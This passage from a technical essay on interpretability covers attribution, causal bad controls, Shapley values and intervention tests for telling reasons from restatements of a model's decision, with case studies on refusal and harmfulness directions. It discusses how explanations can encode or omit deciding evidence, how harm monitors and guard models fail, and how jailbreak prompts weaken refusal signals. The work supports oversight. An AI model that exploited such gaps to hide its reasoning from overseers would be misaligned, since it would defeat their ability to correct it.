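EVAL-X detects the shortest versions, but the encoding passes at 10 words and almost matches the classifier at 100. Unlike a patient's height, these words are real evidence about the film, but the encoding picks them to fit a verdict. For a mixed review with a positive verdict, it will tend to select the praise and leave out the criticism. An evaluator model can detect an arbitrary code much more easily than a one-sided selection.

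The second encoding searches the review for a single word that makes EVAL-X output the desired label. With access to EVAL-X, this would match the classifier's accuracy exactly. Without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of their own and combined their votes. This version passed the accuracy test at 50 words and above.

Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot be encoding. This is compatible with Hsia and colleagues' findings because the proof uses the log-probability of the label, which also penalises misplaced confidence, while the film-review test mainly counted correct labels.

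The proof is also little help when an explanation has to be short. Puli and colleagues give an example with three coin flips, a, b and c. The label equals a with 90% probability if c is 1, and equals b with 90% probability if c is 0. An explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. From a alone, we can predict the label with 70% confidence, and knowing why the explainer chose a raises this to 90%. The explanation is therefore encoding, but it scores higher under EVAL-X than a non-encoding explanation that always shows c, with an average log-probability of −0.44 compared with −0.69. The best score, −0.33, requires showing two features.

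Their remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the choice of features, beyond their values)

The test used images made of four patches, where the colour of two patches determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. Higher scores are better, and α was 20.

| Explanation | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal picture that matters | −0.34 | −0.38 |
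| Always the same picture | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the picture that matters, without the colour | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Position of the patch as a code for the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks the third explanation above the second, although only the third is encoding. STRIPE-X reverses the order. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it gave the third explanation for every image, so its perfect record in Ellinson and colleagues' tests probably depended on being allowed to select enough inputs to include the switch. STRIPE-X can also produce wrong scores, because it relies on trained models to estimate both terms and those estimates can be poor.

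### Explanations that language models write

Language models also encode when they explain their own answers. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. A second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for every word it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

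A written explanation can also repeat the answer. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations for true-or-false questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. On an older metric, explanations that only stated the answer scored 0.406, while the relevant facts scored 0.138. The paper's own metric, which trains an evaluator to ignore words that give the answer away, scored the bare answers 0.038 and the facts 0.115. These bare answers state the answer openly, as "say Austin" does, whereas in the Llama 3 explanations each word was relevant and the problem was what the model left out.

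### Attribution for the token the model produced

Attribution inside a language model usually starts from a token the model has already produced. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) extends this to whole responses by scoring inputs by their contribution to the log-probability of the full generated text. In the 2023 paper's terms, these methods are class-dependent, with the model's own output as the class.

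If the software always picks the most likely token, the prompt determines the output, and the risk is that the explanation makes that output look more likely than it was. The problem is more serious when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 60% and "Houston" 40%, and the software draws "Austin" in one run and "Houston" in another. The activations before the draw are identical, so they can't explain the difference. Yet attribution produces a different list of reasons for each city, and each list makes its city look like the natural choice. This matches the case where a method uses the true label, because the explanation method uses the result of a random draw, which the model's activations do not contain.

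The scoring formula affects how much evidence for the alternatives disappears. Take a feature whose only effect is to raise a rival token's logit by 1, and suppose the rival has a probability of 2%. A gradient-based method would give this feature the following scores:

| What the attribution explains | Score of the feature |
|---|---|
| Logit of the chosen token | 0 |
| Log-probability of the chosen token | −0.02 |
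| Chosen token's logit minus the rival's | −1 |

The first two scores are so small that the feature would probably not appear on the list. The third keeps it visible, as long as the analyst does not discard negative scores.

This matters most when an overseer wants to know what the model took into account. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request, although features for harm made a refusal more likely. Attribution for the first word of the compliant answer may give those features almost no credit. The overseer could then conclude that the model did not represent the harm, when other features outweighed the harm features, and these two failures call for different corrections.

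Attribution for the produced token is harmless when the question is only how the model came to write that word. It also barely distorts the model's apparent confidence when the model was nearly certain, since an explanation cannot overstate a probability of 98% by more than two points. Even then, it can hide a conflict, because a logit difference of 4 (about 98%) could come from contributions of 7 in favour and 3 against.

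Explaining the same outcome for every prompt is safer. Jethani and colleagues (2023) defend class-dependent methods for this use, such as finding which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing. An overseer studying refusals could likewise explain the difference between a refusal and a compliant answer on every prompt, whichever the model gave. The choice of target then carries no information about what the model did. For a single decision, the overseer can also compute scores for the strongest alternative, or contrast paired completions.

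A feature's location can also be misleading about what the feature contains. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) examined image classifiers that base their explanations on regions of a picture. In these models, information from the rest of the picture can reach a region's representation before the classifier uses it. On a dataset of pets, one classifier's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 3.0% when it had to process each region in isolation, and retraining raised it only to 12.0%. Another classifier, originally at 94.7%, recovered to 91.3% after retraining, so the problem is avoidable. In a language model, a feature on the last word of a prompt may likewise reflect the whole prompt, and highlighting that word does not show where the information came from.

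An overseer can check a finished list for one-sidedness by giving it to readers who have not seen the output and asking them how likely each candidate answer is. If they give 95% to an answer that the model gave 60%, the list probably omits evidence for the alternatives. The overseer should first remove any features the leakage audit flagged as output features, because a reader who sees "say Austin" will guess "Austin" even if the rest of the list is balanced.

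## Choosing what to hold fixed: bad controls

An attribution method measures a feature's contribution by varying that feature while holding other things fixed. The choice of what to hold fixed can shift credit from a cause to a feature that restates the decision. Economists face the same problem when they estimate how much a college degree raises earnings. If they compare graduates with non-graduates in the same occupation to make the comparison fairer, they remove part of the degree's effect, because a degree helps people enter better-paid occupations. They also introduce a new bias, because people who reached a well-paid occupation without a degree probably have other advantages.

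Occupation is a bad control in this example, meaning that holding it fixed distorts the estimated effect. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) traces warnings about such variables back to at least 1984, when the statistician Paul Rosenbaum wrote about them. It also quotes a 2009 textbook by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, which defines bad controls as variables that are themselves outcomes of the cause under study, and good controls as variables whose values were already set when the cause was determined.

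This rule, much like the cut-off, is about timing. Cinelli and colleagues show that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. They instead use a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. An estimate of the total effect of X on Y should hold fixed a set of variables that blocks every non-causal path between X and Y, leaves every causal path open, and opens no new non-causal path.

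### Mediators, descendants and common effects

A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome, as Z does in X → Z → Y. Holding Z fixed blocks the path, so X seems to have no effect. The "say Austin" feature mediates between the "Texas" features and the token "Austin", so an analyst who wants the total effect of "Texas" must let "say Austin" vary.

Controlling for a descendant of a mediator can cause similar bias, even if the descendant doesn't affect the outcome. In X → M → Y with a side arrow M → Z, Z carries information about M, so holding Z fixed partly holds M fixed. By-product features are variables like Z. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias as control for an intermediate variable or a "descending proxy" of one, which covers both cases. The rule is to leave mediators and everything they affect out of the controls.

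Holding a common effect fixed causes a different kind of error. In X → Z ← U, the causes X and U may be independent, but they become related once we hold Z fixed, because if one of them did not cause Z, the other probably did. If U also affects Y, this new relation distorts the estimate for X. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of low birth weight. Among underweight babies, those born to smokers had lower mortality than those born to non-smokers, although smokers' babies had higher mortality overall. A plausible explanation is that a non-smoker's baby must be underweight for another reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking. The rule is to avoid holding fixed a common effect of X and another cause of Y, or any descendant of that common effect.

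A decision is a common effect of all the reasons for it, and every restating feature is a descendant of the decision. Selecting cases by their outcome, such as studying only the prompts that a model refused, therefore has a similar effect to holding a restatement fixed. In the toy model, A and B are independent, but among cases where Y is above zero their correlation is −0.37. If we regress Y on one variable at a time, this selection lowers A's coefficient from 2.2 to 1.68 and B's from 1.0 to 0.41, so the weaker reason loses more than half of its apparent effect.

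*Bad Controls*, part of an online textbook, simulates these cases with 10,000 observations each. The true total effect of X on Y is 1 in every row, and U is a cause that the analyst cannot observe.

| Z, the variable held fixed | Causal graph | Estimate without Z | Estimate with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | X → Z → Y | 1.03 | 0.02 |
| Descendant of a mediator | X → M → Y, M → Z | 0.99 | 0.49 |
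| Common effect of X and U | X → Y, X → Z ← U → Y | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Effect of the outcome | X → Y → Z | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Mediator that shares a cause with Y | X → Z → Y, Z ← U → Y | 1.01 | −0.47 |

A variable that comes before X can also be a bad control. This can happen when Z has two hidden causes, one that also affects X and another that also affects Y. In the textbook's simulation, controlling for Z moved the estimated effect of X on Y from 2.01 to 2.80, when the true effect was 2. A feature dated before the cut-off is therefore eligible for credit but may not be safe to hold fixed.

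### When to hold a mediator fixed

Sometimes the direct effect is the one we want. An overseer might ask whether the "Texas" features affect the answer by any route other than "say Austin". This calls for the controlled direct effect, which Cinelli and colleagues define as:

direct effect of X = E[Y | do(X = x + 1), do(Z = z)] − E[Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)]

E stands for the average, and "do" means that someone sets the variable to that value instead of waiting for it to occur. In the toy model, the direct effect of A with R held fixed is 0.2, which comes from the path that bypasses the decision.

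A regression can estimate the direct effect only if the mediator and the outcome share no hidden cause. In the last row of the table, they do share one. X affects Y only through Z, so its direct effect is 0 and its total effect is 1, but the regression gives −0.47. Setting Z by intervention would avoid this error because it cuts the link between Z and the hidden cause.

Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, also allows exceptions when the aim is to estimate the total effect. One is adjusting for a variable measured after the treatment when it can stand in for an important earlier variable nobody measured, such as using a test score from the second year of high school in place of one from before high school. An evaluator might face this situation if an SAE has a later copy of a "Texas" feature but no early one. Holding the copy fixed while studying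 another feature may be better than not controlling for the state. Rosenbaum advises checking how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about the treatment's effect on the stand-in.

### How an inert feature takes the credit

The table below shows how much these choices matter in the toy model. Each row is a separate regression of Y on the variables with an entry in that row.

| Variables included | A | B | R | S |
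|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.2 | 1.0 | | |
| A, B and R | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | |
| A, B and S | 2.2 | 1.0 | | 0 |
| A only | 2.2 | | | |
| A and S | 0.28 | | | 1.92 |

The first row follows from replacing R with its definition:

Y = 2R + 0.2A = 2(A + 0.5B + noise in R) + 0.2A = 2.2A + B + 2 × (noise in R)

Once the regression includes R, it recovers the original equation, Y = 2R + 0.2A. B's coefficient drops to zero because B affects Y only through R. Both regressions are correct, but the first gives the total effects of the evidence and the second gives the direct effects.

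The last row is more worrying, because S does not affect Y at all. Suppose nobody has measured B. To find the coefficient of S in a regression that also includes A, we remove from S and from Y whatever A can predict:

S − A = 0.5B + noise in S

Y − 2.2A = B + 2 × (noise in R)

The coefficient of S is the covariance of these two remainders divided by the variance of the first:

coefficient of S = 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 0.01) = 1.92

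coefficient of A = 2.2 − 1.92 = 0.28

Subtracting A from S leaves an almost perfect record of B, so S substitutes for B, the cause missing from the regression. But S also contains A, so A's own coefficient falls to offset what is already counted through S.

Of A's total effect of 2.2, 2.0 passes through the decision. The share of that 2.0 that A keeps depends on two quantities:

share A keeps = variance of the noise in S ÷ (variance of the noise in S + variance that missing causes add to D)

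Here the share is 0.01 ÷ 0.26, or about 4%. A is therefore credited with 0.08 of the 2.0, and adding its bypass of 0.2 gives a total of 0.28. A by-product receives more credit when it copies the decision more accurately. If no causes are missing, the share is 100% and S receives no credit, which is why S is harmless in the third row.

Omitting even a minor cause can distort the coefficients. If B's weight in the decision were 0.1 instead of 0.5, B would supply only about 1% of the variation in D, but leaving it out would still give S a coefficient of 1.0 and reduce A's to 1.2. SAEs leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so an analyst can rarely assume that a list of features includes every cause.

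### Probes that select their own features

An SAE has far too many features for an ordinary regression, so analysts often fit a sparse probe, which keeps only a few. A common method, LASSO, minimises:

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

A large λ forces most coefficients to zero. In the toy model, with all four variables scaled to the same spread, R enters the probe first as λ falls. A enters only once λ has dropped to 16% of the level at which R entered, and B never enters. A sparse probe over all the features therefore tends to keep the restatement and drop the evidence.

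Removing R does not solve the problem. S now enters first, followed by A when λ is at 22% of its starting level and B when it is at 2%. With no penalty, the probe would give A and B their correct coefficients and S a coefficient of zero. The penalty favours S because using one accurate summary incurs a smaller penalty than using two separate reasons.

Economists have found that automatic selection also picks up bad controls in their data. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, tested a method that uses LASSO twice to keep every variable that helps predict the cause or the outcome. They simulated 1,000 observations with 100 candidate controls, of which 10 mattered. When those 10 were good controls, the double method recovered the true effect and plain LASSO did not. When the 10 were bad controls with two hidden causes, like the early variable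 described above, the result reversed, because the double method is designed to find variables that predict the cause and these predicted it very well.

Hünermund and colleagues conclude that each control must be justified individually from knowledge of the subject, which is hard when there are many candidates. For most SAE features, nobody has that knowledge. An evaluator can at least apply the cut-off before fitting the probe, which prevents the penalty from selecting late restatements. This does not remove early features that record which decision the model was leaning towards.

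### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Each edge in an attribution graph is a direct effect, calculated with every other feature held fixed. Because the calculation uses the model's weights instead of correlations between prompts, holding a feature fixed doesn't create false relations between its causes. The only risk is that it blocks a path, and adding up the effects along all paths restores the total effect. For A in the toy model, the path through the decision contributes 1 × 1 × 2 and the bypass contributes 0.2, so the total effect is 2.2.

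This works only while the mediators stay in the graph. If an analyst recognises R as a restatement and deletes it from the finished graph, A's only remaining connection to Y is its bypass of 0.2, and B has none. The remaining edges were computed with R fixed, so deleting R does not return its credit to A and B the way leaving it out of a regression does. To remove "say Austin" from a graph, the analyst should recompute the edges so that they include the paths through it.

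Freezing attention also holds a mediator fixed. Suppose an attention head passes on 4 units of support for answer "B", multiplied by an attention weight. The weight is 0.9 if a feature for "this option is correct" is on, and 0.1 if it is off. Switching the feature off would cut the support from 3.6 to 0.4. If the method freezes the weight at 0.9, switching the feature off doesn't change the support, so the feature gets no credit. This probably happened in the multiple-choice question about World War II.

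Error nodes can block paths in the same way, because the graph holds them fixed. If "Texas" affects the answer partly through activity that the features don't capture, freezing the error nodes removes that part of its effect.

### Shapley values and the order of features

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, do not commit to one set of fixed features. They add the features one at a time and record how much each addition changes the expected output:

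credit of feature i in one order = v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it)

Here v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S. A feature's Shapley value averages its credit over all possible orders of the features, so it mixes many choices of what to hold fixed.

The result depends on how the method fills in unknown features. Marginal Shapley values use typical values regardless of the known features, while conditional ones use values that usually occur with the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only if the features are independent, and a restating feature depends almost entirely on its causes.

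Conditional scores can give credit to a variable that is unrelated to the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood glucose, so glucose is their common effect. Under the paper's equation, a glucose reading of 125 implies a 3% chance of diabetes if the breakfast had the average carbohydrate value of 60, but a 96% chance if the value was 20. The Shapley value for carbohydrates is therefore negative when the patient ate a lot of them, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

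Scoring each feature alone would avoid this error, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe propose setting the other features by intervention while still observing the feature being scored. This method gives carbohydrates a score of zero, but it would not remove by-products, because a by-product predicts the outcome on its own. In the toy model, S would score about 1.1.

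In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) intervene on all the known features, including the one being scored, and let the rest respond. Each score then splits into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other features. Marginal Shapley values contain only the direct effect.

We can also choose which orders to average over. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. They argue that if one feature completely determines another, we may want to give the cause all of the credit. They tested this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, placing age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary Shapley values but the largest score under the asymmetric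 version, because it helps predict many of the later features.

In the toy model, the two choices have different effects. The scores in each row add up to 3.2, the value of Y in the case being explained.

| Shapley values | A | B | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Conditional, all orders | 0.72 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Causal, all orders | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Conditional, causes first | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
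| Causal, causes first | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

With conditional values averaged over all orders, the inert by-product S scores higher than the main cause A. Using interventions reduces S to zero, but R still scores highest. Putting the causes first gives all the credit to A and B, however the method fills in the unknown features. If B is missing, however, the last two rows differ. A keeps its 2.2 in both, but the conditional version splits the remaining 1.0 almost equally between R and S, while the causal version gives it all to R.

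Which version to use depends on the purpose of the explanation. Heskes and colleagues compare two days in Washington, D.C., one in October and one in December, both with a temperature of about 13°C and a prediction of just over 6,000 bike rentals. Marginal values give nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Asymmetric values attribute the predictions mostly to season, and causal values over all orders attribute them to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues suggest that the asymmetric version may be preferable when the features have a clear order in time.

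A language model's layers run in sequence, so they could supply such an order, but it is safer to impose one only where there is evidence that one feature affects the other. Heskes and colleagues also found that asymmetric values depend on the order of features even when those features have no effect on each other. In their example, a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is on. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each feature 1/4. If we put one feature first, its score drops to 0 and the other's rises to 1/2. Ordering unconnected features by layer could therefore shift credit towards the later one, which is the opposite of what an overseer wants.

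Software for these methods leaves the causal judgements to the user. *shapr* (2025) computes causal and asymmetric values from a partial order that the user supplies. For the causal version, the user must also state whether features in the same group share a hidden cause. Even causal knowledge does not always settle a ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that conditional scores cannot reliably rank two correlated features that have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Near-duplicate SAE features may come close to meeting these conditions, and scoring them as a group avoids having to rank them.

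### A known graph with approximate features

Economists have to justify their causal graphs with assumptions, because they can rarely tell from data alone which way the arrows run. In a language model, the software specifies every operation, so an analyst knows which neurons feed into which others, and no unobserved neuron can be a common cause of two observed ones. For this reason, Karimi (2026), in *Position*, describes research on model internals as a case of exact causal discovery.

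But Karimi adds that people cannot follow billions of low-level parts, so researchers have to group them into higher-level variables. SAE features are an approximate way to do this. An SAE can miss a cause, leaving the analyst like someone who has measured A but not B. It can also split a cause among several features, or merge a cause with a restatement. The decision may not have its own feature. The graph of neurons is still exact, but the graph of features again depends partly on assumptions, so the analyst can again choose bad controls.

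The analogy with economics also fails in a way that makes regression less useful. Random noise in the toy model's R lets a regression distinguish it from A and B. A language model adds no such noise when it processes a prompt, so any differences between a restatement and the decision come from other influences in the text. If R copied D exactly, it would always equal A + 0.5B, and the equations Y = 2.2A + B and Y = 2R + 0.2A would fit any amount of data equally well.

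Holding the whole prompt fixed would rule out confounding by the text, but it would also fix every activation, so the regression would have no variation to use. To vary one feature while the prompt stays the same, the evaluator has to change its activation inside the model.

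## Testing by intervention which side of the decision a feature lies on

Ablating a feature is the simplest way to change it inside the model, and is enough to determine whether the feature is a by-product. In the toy model, setting S to zero leaves Y unchanged, even though the two are closely correlated. Ablation does not identify an output feature, however, because removing R lowers Y more than removing either piece of evidence does. An evaluator who treats a large drop as proof that a feature is a reason will therefore mistake R for a reason again.

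A feature with a large effect on the output can come before or after the model's decision, so an evaluator has to measure something besides the output to tell which.

### A test in two directions

The test has two experiments. The evaluator first changes the evidence and checks whether the feature changes in response, then changes the feature and checks whether other consequences of the decision change too. In the toy model, S can serve as one of these consequences.

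| Variable set to zero | D | R | S | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| A (evidence) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B (evidence) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| D (decision) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| R (output feature) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| S (by-product) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.2 |

Changing the evidence moves D, R and S by the same amount, so the first experiment shows that R and S are tied to the decision but cannot be used to distinguish them from it. In the second experiment, setting either D or R to zero lowers Y to 0.2, but S falls to zero when D is set to zero and stays at 1.5 when R is. R therefore comes after the decision, because it affects the output without affecting S, the decision's other consequence.

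The first experiment is still useful, because it separates reasons from the decision. A reason follows only part of the evidence. In the Dallas example, "Texas" should respond if we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" but not if we replace "capital" with "largest city", whereas "say Austin" should respond to both. This gives each type of feature its own pattern:

| Type of feature | Evidence that moves it | Does changing it move the output? | Does changing it move other consequences? |
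|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | All | Yes | Yes |
| Output feature | All | Yes | No |
| By-product | All | No | No |

In a language model, it is hard to find a suitable second consequence to watch. The feature must be able to affect it. Activations in earlier layers cannot respond to a later feature within the same pass, so seeing no change in them is not evidence either way. The second consequence also must not be computed from the restatement being tested. If S copied R instead of D, setting R to zero would change S too, and R would be mistaken for the decision. The test is therefore more reliable when S stays the same, which suggests a restatement, than when S changes, which suggests a cause.

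Measuring the effect on another behaviour may work better than measuring it on another feature. For instance, the evaluator could make the same internal change but ask for the first letter of the capital instead of its name. Changing the decision should turn "A" into another letter, while changing a feature that only promotes the token "Austin" should have little effect. The evaluator has to measure this before the model writes any altered text, or keep the text the same in both runs. Otherwise the model will read its new answer and adjust everything that follows. The experiments that steered early-formed answers could not rule out this effect.

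### Why statistics from ordinary prompts cannot replace the experiment

Analysts often choose features that vary closely with the output, and only then steer or ablate them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that statistics measuring this relationship generally do not determine an intervention's effect. Suppose an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed prompts. A second model could give the same output on every one of those prompts but respond to the edit with any strength, positive or negative. Correlations, probe weights and significance tests would be identical for the two models, so they cannot determine the edit's effect.

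In the paper's experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. This was partly because the researchers compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions.

Someone with access to the model can also compute the gradient, which does determine the effect of a small edit. Guo and colleagues use it to split the error of a linear probe into three parts:

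probe's prediction − first-order effect = curvature + omitted activations − link between edit and sensitivity

The first-order effect is the gradient times the edit, averaged over prompts. The first term, curvature, arises because a probe fits one slope across all prompts, and that slope may differ from the model's slope near any given prompt. The second term comes from activations that normally move with the feature but that the edit doesn't change. The third appears when the edit's size and the model's sensitivity vary together, as can happen when an analyst ablates a rarely active feature.

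The second term covers the by-product problem. In one of the paper's examples, an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, and the model uses only the second. Raising the first number does not change the output, although a probe on it implies that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1.

In one real example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance score computed from ordinary prompts ranked one SAE feature first and another 23rd out of 39. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability to 0.403, while ablating the top feature hardly changed it, even though that edit was four times as large. The gradient approximately predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so the overall results are better evidence.

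They ablated single features in four models. When the output changed, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probes scored below 50% partly because each one read only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for any feature that was active only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong. When they steered features at five times their highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half in most cases.

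The results are a good reason to choose features by gradient when the aim is to change the output. But R would still be the best choice in the toy model by that standard. Guo and colleagues treat whether a feature is the mechanism behind a behaviour as a broader question, which their measure does not settle.

Patching has the same limitation. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that chooses moves on a game board. The researchers replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from a similar board that had a different best move. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the patch. At layers 13, 17 and 21, the patch made no difference. The paper concludes that the late layers turn the board into a move. But, as with the sentences containing "so" and "yet", the model may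 have chosen the move earlier, at another token.

### Installing, removing and restoring a feature

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, developed a procedure close to the two-way test. They use pairs of prompts, of which one brings out a behaviour and the other does not, and they give a feature only values that it takes on real prompts. Installation copies the feature's value from the first prompt into the second. Removal copies the value in the opposite direction. For a rescue, they make an upstream change that alters the behaviour, then restore the feature's original value further downstream:

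installation = behaviour gained by the second prompt ÷ normal difference between the prompts

removal = behaviour lost by the first prompt ÷ normal difference between the prompts

rescue = behaviour recovered ÷ behaviour changed by the upstream edit

Installation tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, and the other two measure how much the model depends on the feature. Che and Li applied these tests to two behaviours: choosing between singular and plural verbs, and abstaining, for example by saying "I don't know", when asked about an unfamiliar person, film, city or song.

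| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 verb-agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| "Unknown entity" SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| "Known entity" SAE feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

In Llama, the direction is almost enough to produce abstention, but removing it at the same token has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. The reverse is true in Gemma. The effects of the two SAE features are so uncertain that they could be zero.

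The verb-agreement features do well on all three tests, but an output feature would too. When we compare the toy model's usual case with one where A and B are both zero, R scores 0.94 for both installation and removal, while A scores only 0.69 for both. If we set A to zero and then restore R, R scores 0.91 for rescue. High scores establish that a feature mediates the behaviour, but because the tests measure only the choice of verb, they do not establish whether the verb-agreement features represent the number of the subject or only that choice.

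Che and Li also found a feature that looks like a by-product. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when they asked about something by its common name instead of a rare alias, and the "known entity" feature was more active. Copying the whole activation vector from the common name to the alias raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The feature responds to the evidence, but changing it at that token did not improve accuracy.

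### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusal in chat models is an instructive real case. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the request.

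As in a leakage audit, the informative cases are harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but resembled other accepted requests at the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the first position represents whether the request is harmful and the second represents whether the model will refuse.

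They then took the difference between the harmful and harmless groups at the first position as a harmfulness direction, and compared it with a refusal direction. Steering a harmless request along either direction made the models refuse it, so measuring only refusals would not distinguish them. But the two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean identical directions.

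To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction thus changes the model's judgement of the request as well as the refusal, as we would expect from a reason, while the refusal direction generally changes only the refusal.

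However, models also use "No" to refuse. If the refusal direction promotes such words, it could keep the answer at "No" even if the model's judgement had changed. An example from Zhao and colleagues supports this worry. Adding the refusal direction on a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in effect denied that the request was harmful. The direction seems more likely to have promoted the word than to have made the request look harmless to the model. This makes the refusal direction look like an output feature, but it also makes the "No" on harmless requests less conclusive evidence that the model's judgement was unchanged.

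The experiment also leaves open whether the refusal direction is the decision to refuse or a restatement of it. The model's answer to the question about harm depends on the reason for the decision, so changing the decision would not affect that answer. In the toy model, A stays at 1 whether we change D or R. To tell the decision from its restatement, an evaluator would need to measure another consequence of the decision, for example by asking the model to answer with one of two arbitrary letters to indicate whether it will help. If steering along the refusal direction also changed the letter, the direction would be more than a preference for certain words.

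The most useful result for an overseer is that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. On some prompts designed to get past refusals, the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal stayed strong. An explanation built only from refusal features would miss that the model had represented the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal to detect harmful requests. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

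A later paper, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), reports that such monitors do no better than the model's own behaviour when false alarm rates are equal. It also cites Karne's finding that guard models and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones. Karne attributes this to explicit wording, which drives both refusals and flags. A direction labelled "harmfulness" may therefore partly track how explicitly a request is worded.

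#### A cause that acts after the decision

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that in two chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the persona representation acts in the late layers, after the model has computed a refusal signal, and influences whether that signal reaches the output. "Downstream" in the title therefore refers to how refusal is expressed, not how it is computed. The persona direction is also not simply the refusal direction with the opposite sign, because the cosine similarity between the two is only −0.18 in one model and −0.28 in the other.

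A late gate like this matches none of the four patterns above. We can add one to the toy model by multiplying R's contribution by a variable G that is normally 1:

Y = 2 × G × R + 0.2A

G is a separate cause of the outcome that acts after the decision. Setting G to zero lowers Y to 0.2, just as removing D or R does. But G does not vary with A or B, so it isn't a restatement of the decision, and changing G does not affect D or S, so it isn't a reason for the decision. An overseer who finds a feature like G learns why the model's decision did or did not show in its answer, but still has to find out why the model made that decision.

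### Edits outside the normal range

An intervention can have a large effect because it puts the model in a state that no real prompt produces. Earlier work had shown that steering Gemma's "unknown entity" feature makes the model abstain. Che and Li reproduced this result, raising abstentions on questions about unfamiliar subjects from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature at a single token to a high value within its normal range, and abstentions rose by 1.5 points, which could be chance. When they set it at the same token to the far higher value that the published steering reaches, abstentions rose by 12 points. This 12-point rise is the fair comparison for the 1.5-point rise, because the original method also steered later tokens.

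Natural values can still have an effect, despite the weak result. When Che and Li set a refusal direction to a value typical of refused requests, refusals rose by 29 points.

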